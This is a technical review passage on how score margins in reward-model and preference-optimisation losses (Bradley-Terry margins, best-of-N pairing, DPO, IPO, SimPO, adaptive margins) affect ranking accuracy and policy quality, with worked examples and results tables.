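Soudry and colleagues also kept training an image classifier long after it had fitted the training data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the loss on validation images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The classifier made fewer mistakes but became more over-confident on those that remained. Widening gaps can therefore accompany better accuracy. But preference labels are much noisier than labels on photographs, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models became less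 accurate on new pairs after only three passes.

### Breiman's counterexample

The best-known case in which larger margins went with more errors comes from research on boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, such as small decision trees, by weighted vote. The margin on a training example is the weighted share of votes for the right answer minus the share for the wrong one. Because it is a difference between shares, it lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't change if every weight is doubled.

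AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, often keeps improving on test data after it has classified every training example correctly. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) describes how Schapire and colleagues explained this in 1998 by proving that, for any threshold θ, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below θ plus a complexity term. This term shrinks as θ and the number of examples grow, and it is larger when the simple classifiers that boosting combines come from a richer set. Extra rounds of boosting can therefore lower the bound by increasing margins, even when the training error is zero.

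In 1999 the statistician Leo Breiman derived a sharper bound that uses only the smallest margin in the training set. He then built arc-gv, an algorithm that maximises this margin. According to *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019), arc-gv produced better margins than AdaBoost on 98% of the training data, yet AdaBoost had the lower test error. Breiman concluded that margins might not explain AdaBoost's success.

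In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) reproduced Breiman's main result and traced it to the depth of the trees. Breiman had tried to keep complexity equal by giving every tree the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were deeper on average. A tree with 16 leaves can be shallow enough to reach every answer in four questions, or deep enough to need 15 for some. Deeper trees can single out individual training examples more easily, so arc-gv had achieved its larger margins with more complex classifiers.

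Reyzin and Schapire then limited both algorithms to decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Arc-gv's smallest margin was still larger than AdaBoost's, but *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) reports that AdaBoost had much larger margins overall and generally did better on test data. The rest of the distribution matters because a set with a larger smallest margin can still have more examples below the threshold θ. For example, if ten examples all have a margin of 0.15, their smallest margin is larger than that of a second set where one example has 0.10 and nine have 0.50. But if θ is 0.4, all ten examples in the first set fall below it, compared with only one in the second.

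These findings reconcile arc-gv with margin theory but do not prove that margins explain the results. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory* (2019) points out that a later algorithm, MD-Boost, outperformed AdaBoost on many standard datasets even though its margins were not uniformly larger.

Large reward models have even more freedom than decision trees to widen gaps by memorising individual pairs. Maximising the smallest gap would also be risky with preference data, because the pair with the smallest gap may well be mislabelled, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues found on HH. Still, arc-gv is only a loose analogy for a required margin inside the sigmoid, because it concentrates on the hardest examples, whereas a uniform required margin shifts training towards easy pairs.

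### A large true gap makes a pair easier to learn

Pukdee and colleagues give a reason to want wide gaps that applies directly to preference learning, but it concerns the true gap. Because a ranking survives any error smaller than the true gap, they can guarantee a minimum accuracy:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − e/k²

where e is an upper limit on the mean squared error of the score gaps. The bound holds for every k, so the best guarantee comes from the k that makes the right-hand side largest. The term e/k² limits the share of pairs whose error exceeds k.

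Suppose 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5, 60% have a true gap of at least 1, and e is 0.05. With k = 0.5 the guarantee is 0.90 − 0.20 = 70%, and with k = 1 it is 0.60 − 0.05 = 55%. If every true gap were twice as wide and the errors stayed the same, k = 1 would guarantee 85%. A loss that doubles the model's score gaps leaves the true gaps unchanged and usually increases the errors, because the model then overestimates the true gaps.

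The error limit e falls as training data grows. It also depends on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Suppose a dataset compares response A with B, and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. Adding 5 points to the scores of both A and B would not change any training gap, but it could reverse the ranking of A and C. If the test includes a comparison of A with C, a flexible model would have a connectivity of zero, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

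One experiment tested the effect of true gaps using 16 artificial items and a known scoring function. It compared the original scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest true gap as large as possible, and drew new preference labels from each set. Models trained on labels from the evenly spaced scores ranked items more accurately, especially with little data, and the advantage was greatest on pairs whose original gaps were smallest. Wider true gaps helped because they made the labels more consistent, whereas a required margin does not change the labels.

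Another experiment kept the scores fixed and varied which items were compared. Connectivity fell when the rejected items were almost always very bad or almost always very good, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. But high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and increasing connectivity did not help when the true gaps were too small to learn.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. They trained only the final layer, which took fixed hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as input. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from a second-generation Skywork model.

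| Training data | Average learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest gaps but beats HH by 4.4 points. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity, since HH and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many safety comparisons, while UltraFeedback mostly contains general requests. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its wider gaps.

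That last explanation is weak because the table reports the gaps the models learned, whereas the theorem concerns true gaps. If these are ordinary score gaps, a gap of 10 corresponds to a predicted probability above 99.99%, far higher than any of the accuracies. The models may simply have scaled up their scores while fitting the training pairs. UltraFeedback also has an obvious advantage on a test made from similar data. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure or increase the true gap in practice.

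### Pairing the best of several responses

One way to get wider true gaps is to generate N responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst or a random one. The Skywork data were built this way, with five responses per prompt. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out how N affects the scores a reward model should learn.

In the simplest version, the rejected response is an independent random sample. If there are many possible responses, the learned gap between two of them is then approximately

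(N − 1) × log(F₁/F₂)

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of responses that score no higher than each of the two. For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.41 with N = 2 and 2.84 with N = 8. The order of the responses stays the same, so a larger N makes the same ranking easier to learn. But almost every comparison then involves one of the very best responses, and the data contain little information about how to rank mediocre ones.

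On artificial data, a larger N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On responses to UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N again helped with few pairs, but N = 2 caught up without moving ahead. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though it required twice as many generated responses. Wider true gaps therefore partly made up for having fewer labels. Similarly, the benefit of Meta's required margin shrank as preference data accumulated. The two effects may have different causes, since best-of-N sampling changes the comparisons, while a required margin changes only the loss.

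### Filtering existing pairs by their gap

Developers can also train only on pairs that already have wide gaps. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on HH, used it to measure the score gap of every training pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the widest gaps. They then used each reward model to train a policy, and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. The table gives the win rate for each method at its best-performing subset size.

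| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Filtering by gap gave the best result for all three policies. The differences are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4 judged 512 answers per policy and choosing the best subset size favours lucky results. With Mistral, even a random 60% of the pairs beat the full dataset by 4.5 points.

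The reward models themselves had about the same pairwise accuracy whether Lin and colleagues selected the pairs by gap or at random. Filtering by gap did raise what they call calibrated accuracy, which is the average probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. But a model can raise this average just by widening its gaps. If it ranks 75% of pairs correctly and every gap is either +1 or −1, it scores 62%. Doubling the gaps raises the score to 69% without changing any rankings, so the increase from filtering is not evidence of better calibration.

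Cleaner labels could explain much of the benefit for the policies. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the recorded label 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. Reward models trained only on the pairs with the narrowest gaps did worse than guessing. Removing pairs with narrow gaps therefore removes many wrong labels, which a required margin cannot do.

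Their theoretical argument for the filter is less convincing. They compare the loss from one hard label with the loss from the true preference probability p. For a single pair, the difference is (1 − p)g, where g is the score gap. They emphasise that 1 − p is small for clear preferences, but g is also small for near-ties. If the model is well calibrated, the difference is zero at a tie, rises to a maximum of 0.28 at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls. The argument therefore does not justify removing near-ties, which by this measure are as harmless as very clear preferences.

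Some researchers have recommended training on pairs with small gaps instead. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, show that the two recommendations concern different gaps. One is the gap a separate reward model assigns to the pair, and the other is the gap implied by the probabilities the policy itself gives to the two responses. They argue that a pair is most useful when the reward model's gap is large and the policy's is still small. They therefore score each pair by subtracting the size of the policy's gap from the size of the reward model's gap.

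They used each measure to select 40% of the pairs for training a policy with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Selecting pairs with either a large reward-model gap or a small policy gap worked better than random selection, and the combined measure worked best. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the combined measure beat random selection by 2.5 points for a Llama policy and 6.2 for a Gemma policy. On Arena Hard, it did so by 4.7 and 7.1 points.

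Using the absolute value of the policy's gap also guards against reward model errors. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy's gap favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gap would have given the pair a very high priority of 11.7, but Huang and colleagues gave it only 0.7.

*Less is More* (2025) is stricter and gives low priority to any pair with a small gap from any source, including gaps implied by small trained policies. Those policies have already learned from a sample of the preferences, so their gaps are partly further evidence of which response is better, whereas Huang and colleagues measure what the policy still has to learn. The two approaches therefore need not contradict each other, even though one favours small policy gaps. Neither supports pushing harder on pairs that the model being trained already ranks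 well, as a uniform required margin does.

Stricter filtering made little difference in another experiment. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated answers from 0 to 6, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy was trained on pairs whose ratings differed by at least a set amount. The win rates are against GPT-4o and corrected for answer length.

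| Minimum rating difference | Pairs selected | Average rating of rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates differ by at most 2.4 points and show no steady trend. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, and a single raw win rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the differences could be due to chance. They used the rating difference only to select the pairs, not in the loss, so the sweep does not test the effect of requiring a margin.

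The strictest filter left only about 1% as many pairs as the loosest, yet the policy did about as well. Wide gaps may have compensated for the missing data, or this policy may have gained little from extra pairs of any kind. Training on 1,815 pairs at every threshold would help distinguish these explanations.

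## What wide score gaps do to the language model trained on them

The width of score gaps usually affects reinforcement learning, but pairwise accuracy doesn't measure it. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore train different policies if one gives wider gaps.

### Score scale and the penalty coefficient

Most RLHF training rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

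J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))]

where r(y) is the score of answer y, π(y) is the policy's probability of writing it, and ρ(y) is the starting model's. Adding a little probability to answer y changes J at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − β. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise J. Solving for π gives

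π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores appear only in the ratio r/β, so doubling all of them has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the result for a pair of answers. Training adds g/β to the log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's, where g is the score gap.

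Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so the correct gap is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The starting model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(1.10/0.5) = 9, and the trained model writes A 69% of the time. If the reward model doubles the gap, training multiplies the odds by 81 instead, and the trained model writes A 95% of the time. Raising β to 1 while the gap stays doubled brings the share of A back to 69%.

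Stretching all gaps by the same factor is therefore harmless if developers retune β, but a required margin inside the sigmoid stretches some gaps more than others. The next table uses the same starting model and the gaps at which the loss with m = 3 settles when people disagree.

| People who prefer A | Correct gap | Policy writes A, β = 0.5 | Gap with m = 3 | Policy writes A, β = 0.5 | Policy writes A, β = 1.68 |
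|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 27% | 1.55 | 85% | 39% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 69% | 3.70 | 99.8% | 69% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 95% | 5.08 | >99.9% | 84% |

The margin makes the gap nearly eight times too wide on the near-tie but only 2.3 times too wide on the clear preference. Raising β to 1.68 corrects the middle row, but the policy then reacts too strongly to the near-tie and too weakly to the clear preference. No single β corrects all three rows. Training runs usually stop well before reaching the best policy, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

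The size of the score gap has no effect on best-of-N sampling, because the system keeps the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

Some reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, already remove the scale of the reward model's scores. They sample a group of answers to one prompt, subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30.

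Normalising scores preserves the shape of their distribution. Scores of 0, 0.2, 5.8 and 6 rank four answers in the same order as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but after normalising they become −1.03, −0.96, 0.96 and 1.03. The best answer then leads the second best by only 0.07, compared with 0.89 for the evenly spaced scores. The policy still learns to avoid the two bad answers, but it learns very little about which good answer is better. Larger margins could have this effect if they split scores into two clusters, as they did in Llama 2.

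### When the scores are too close together

Gaps can also be too narrow. If a policy writes answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and A scores g higher than B, the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to the log-odds of A is p(1 − p)g. A gap of 0.1 therefore gives a tenth of the learning signal of a gap of 1, even though both rank the answers correctly.

Razin and colleagues generalise this using the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. This variance equals half the average squared gap between two randomly sampled answers. They prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

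(average score variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Accuracy does not appear in the formula. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy actually writes.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of prompts whose two answers came from the policy itself. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores, and put all the reward models on the same scale.

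| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was the standard for success. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse because the policy was over-optimised.

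After one training pass, the policy's gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate reward model with artificially narrow score gaps. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

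These results give only limited support to losses that widen gaps. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², but the common scale removes that effect. Razin and colleagues raised the variance by changing the training pairs rather than the loss, and this also raised accuracy on the policy's answers, so it is hard to tell whether variance or accuracy explains the differences among the five trained models. A required margin might raise the variance even on the common scale, because it widens near-ties more than clear preferences, and a policy's answers to one prompt are often close in quality. Nobody seems to have measured this.

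Another experiment used four public reward models. The weakest, RM-Gemma-2B, scored 65.4 on RewardBench and had the highest score variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality. Hong, Lee and colleagues also saw scores and true quality diverge late in training with a standard reward model.

Variance is zero when every answer in a group gets the same score. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, studied questions that a small Qwen model answered correctly in all eight attempts, so a right-or-wrong reward scored every answer the same. They had a larger model rank the correct answers by quality, then trained the small model on the best and worst. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 67.8% to 75.5%. Random rankings left it at 67.7%, so the gain came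 from the information in the ranking and not from contrast alone.

### DPO and its implicit score

DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it by turning the formula for the best policy around:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

The first term is the implicit score. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between their scores. DPO puts this implicit gap into the Bradley-Terry loss.

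A reward model's gaps can double without changing its rankings, but widening the gap in DPO changes the policy itself. At β = 0.1, an implicit gap of 1.10 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 60,000. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

When a pair has a single hard label, DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero relative to the chosen one's, whatever the value of β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the objection that DPO therefore overfits nearly unanimous preferences and the KL penalty has no effect. A separate reward model normally limits this overfitting, and according to *Human Alignment of Large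 Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), removing it takes away an important source of regularisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open whether a slight drop in performance in one of its experiments was a case of over-optimisation.

Yang and colleagues show that DPO already contains a margin. Let d be the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one under the policy, and d₀ the same quantity under the starting model. The loss is

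L = −log σ(βd − βd₀)

so βd₀ acts as a required margin. If the starting model favours the rejected response, the margin is negative, and the loss can fall a long way while the policy still prefers the wrong answer. With a correct gap of 1.10, β = 0.5 and d₀ = −3, the best policy has d = −3 + 2.2 = −0.8, so it writes the rejected response about 2.2 times as often as the chosen one.

They argue that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. But if the labels reflect the true preference rates, the DPO loss is lowest at this policy, which is also the RLHF optimum. The disagreement is about whether that optimum is good enough. They add constraints that keep the effective margin from becoming negative.

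### A finite target and a required margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the gap a finite target. It replaces the score with the probability that people prefer an answer. As *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains, this probability is bounded, whereas DPO's implicit score can grow until it overwhelms the penalty. The loss is

L = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where h = d − d₀ is the change in log-odds since training began and τ plays the role of β. This is margin mean squared error applied to the policy. With τ = 0.1, the target for a unanimous preference is 5. With a 75% majority, the opposing labels bring it down to 2.5. DPO with β = 0.1 has a best value of 11 for the same majority and none for a unanimous preference.

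A finite target can be too small to correct the starting model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the starting model favours the rejected response by more than the target. For example, if the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's starts at d₀ = −8 and the target is an increase of 5, training ends at −3 and the policy still favours the rejected response.

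*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared DPO with IPO, which limits the gap, in four setups using Mistral and Llama 3 policies. IPO scored 3.3 to 6.5 points lower in all four on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for answer length. Limiting the gap was not enough to produce better answers, at least with these settings.

Their own method, SimPO, drops the starting model from the loss and adds a required margin γ:

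L = −log σ(β × (average log-probability per token of chosen − same for rejected) − γ)

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen response must have an average log-probability per token 0.5 higher than the rejected one to meet the margin, so its typical token (a word or word fragment) must be about 1.65 times as probable. The loss keeps widening the gap past this target, as it does with any required margin inside the sigmoid, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes it as pushing only until the gap reaches the target.

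Removing the margin tested its effect directly. The scores below are win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Method | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |

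The margin added almost 5 points on both benchmarks for the base model. It added about 1 point or less for the model already tuned to follow instructions, and that gain could be chance. Without length normalisation, the scores fell below DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, so length normalisation mattered more than the margin.

Meng and colleagues then varied the margin γ in the Mistral-Base setup. As γ increased, the policy's implicit scores ranked unseen pairs more accurately, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Larger margins also made the score gaps vary more and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues suggest that a large margin helps the scores approximate true quality but distorts the probabilities the policy uses to generate text.

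*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) sets γ separately for each pair, using a running record of recent gaps.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

A wider gap does not require a more likely chosen response. The gap also grows if both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. Let u be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the network's weights, and v the gradient of the rejected one's. After a small DPO step,

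change in chosen log-probability ≈ C × (|u|² − u·v)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C × (u·v − |v|²)

where C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the push. The gap always grows, by C|u − v|². But the chosen response becomes more likely only if u·v is less than |u|², and the rejected one becomes less likely only if u·v is less than |v|². If |u|² = 4, |v|² = 9 and u·v = 5, the chosen log-probability falls by C, the rejected one falls by 4C, and the gap widens by 3C. With the two lengths reversed, both responses become more likely, which is worrying if the rejected one is unsafe.

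The product u·v tends to be large when the responses share many words. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen one became less likely, and longer shared endings lowered its probability further.

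When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were trained on human comparisons of summaries, DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, and SimPO and IPO lowered their average log-probabilities per token. Methods that add a separate reward for the chosen response's probability avoided the drop.

A required margin does not change the condition, because in SimPO the margin affects only C. Whether each probability rises or falls still depends on the gradients and the lengths of the two responses. But a larger margin keeps C high after the pair is in the right order, so if both probabilities are falling, they fall further. This may explain why chosen responses became less likely as Meng and colleagues raised the margin, γ, although they did not measure the gradients.

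Lowering both scores is harmless in an ordinary reward model, but in a policy it shifts probability to other answers, and the pair contains no information about those. A lower probability for the chosen response is not always bad, since that response may only be the better of two poor answers. The drop is more clearly a problem when the chosen response is a correct solution that the policy should reproduce.

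### Preferences over preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested margins on both ranking and writing. They avoid numerical ratings of preference strength, which annotators often use inconsistently. An annotator instead sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and decides which is stronger. The gap on the weaker preference then becomes the required margin for the stronger one:

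L = −log σ(g_strong − m), with m = g_weak limited to between 0 and 10

The same loss could train a reward model, but the experiments use DPO's implicit gaps. Training treats m as a constant because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A slowly updated copy of the policy calculates m. Without this copy and the limit of 10, the loss fluctuated and could explode.

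If the strong gap is 2 and the weak gap is 1.5, the push is 0.38, compared with 0.12 under plain DPO. The margin also grows during training. If every pair had the same gap, the margin would equal that gap and the push would stay at 0.5 until the gaps reached 10. Under plain DPO, the push would shrink as the gaps widened. The method therefore adds information about strength and also trains the policy harder.

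Chittepu and colleagues built the comparisons in two ways. Iterative sampling takes each preference in turn and compares it with two weaker ones, so every preference gets equal weight. Random sampling compares preferences drawn at random. Because the loss widens only the stronger preference's score gap, a preference stronger than 90% of the others then gets about nine times as much training as one stronger than only 10%. Random sampling therefore combines a margin with something close to the Scaled Bradley-Terry weighting.

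The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with six random seeds. UltraRM, a larger reward model, judged each policy's answers against plain DPO's. "Rated margin" puts the difference between the two responses' ratings inside the sigmoid, and "rated weight" puts it outside.

| Loss | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
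|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rated margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Rated weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling had by far the highest accuracy, but its policy wrote worse answers, according to UltraRM, than the policies trained with random sampling or the rated margin. Random sampling had the lowest accuracy, but its policy wrote the best answers by the same measure. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, with 82% accuracy and a 56% win rate for iterative sampling, compared with 71% accuracy and a 63% win rate for random sampling.

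Chittepu and colleagues explain that iterative sampling ranks more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. This fits their breakdown by preference strength, but it does not explain why iterative sampling beats plain DPO, which also weights every preference equally, by almost 9 points. On RewardBench, iterative sampling scored 12 points higher than plain DPO in Chat but 6 points lower in Reasoning, so the extra accuracy did not carry over to every kind of comparison.

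They support the explanation with a bound for linear reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

share of new pairs misranked ≤ L̂/log 2 + (2ΛR/n) × √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

Here L̂ is the average training loss including the margins, n is the number of pairs, mᵢ is the margin of pair i, Λ limits the length of the weight vector, and R limits the differences between the two responses' features. Small margins make the middle term large. Random sampling trains less on weak preferences, so they argue that it has a smaller middle term and should generalise better.

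But larger margins also raise the first term. Suppose n is 10,000, ΛR is 10 and every score gap is 5. Raising all the margins from 1 to 3 lowers the middle term from 0.20 to 0.07 but raises the first from 0.03 to 0.18, so the bound gets slightly worse. The bound is also infinite if any margin is zero, as all of them are when DPO training starts. Most importantly, the bound applies only to ranking new pairs from the same source as the training data, not to the quality of a policy's writing. Iterative sampling was 9 points more accurate at that ranking.

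The split between ranking and writing also appears in a smaller experiment with 5,000 pairs, where GPT-4.1-mini compared the strengths of the preferences.

| Loss | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.8% | 73.1 | – | 7.7% |
| Margin of 1 | 61.5% | 73.5 | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| Rated margin | 61.3% | 73.8 | 56.9% | 10.4% |
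| Rated weight | 64.0% | 73.5 | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Random sampling | 63.0% | 73.6 | 62.2% | 11.1% |

The rated margin lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 61.3%, but the policy trained with it won 56.9% of comparisons with plain DPO. The rated weight gave the best accuracy, but its policy barely beat plain DPO at writing. Accuracy alone, the measure used in most reward-model comparisons, would have favoured the weight and ruled out the margin.

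Margins may help because they move the policy further from the starting model in the same number of steps. All the methods used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, and Chittepu and colleagues do not report a plain DPO run with either one retuned. A lower β or a higher learning rate might have given plain DPO some of the same benefit.

Random sampling also had more training, because using two comparisons per preference doubles the number of training examples. Chittepu and colleagues checked this on the full dataset by giving the other losses a second pass. The rated margin's win rate fell from 61.3% to 56.1%, the rated weight's rose from 53.7% to 59.5%, and none matched random sampling's 62.4%. But on a subset of 7,500 pairs, random sampling won only 57% with one comparison per preference, less than the rated margin's 60%. Its win rate rose to 71% with two comparisons and 77% with four. The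 reported 17-point advantage on small datasets therefore compares policies that had very different amounts of training.

Finally, they corrupted the labels that record which preference is stronger, but left the winner of each pair unchanged. In one test, the most severe setting made these labels almost random. When two preferences differed in strength by 2 rating points, for example, the label was right only 53% of the time. Random sampling still won 59% of comparisons with plain DPO, and iterative sampling reached 84% accuracy, more than with clean labels. In another test, which flipped labels regardless of how close the preferences were, win rates fell as the noise increased. The first test comes close to the missing control for margins based on preference strength, which would keep the margins but no longer match them to the right pairs. It suggests that much of the benefit came from the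 margins themselves or the extra training, and only part from knowing which preferences were strong.
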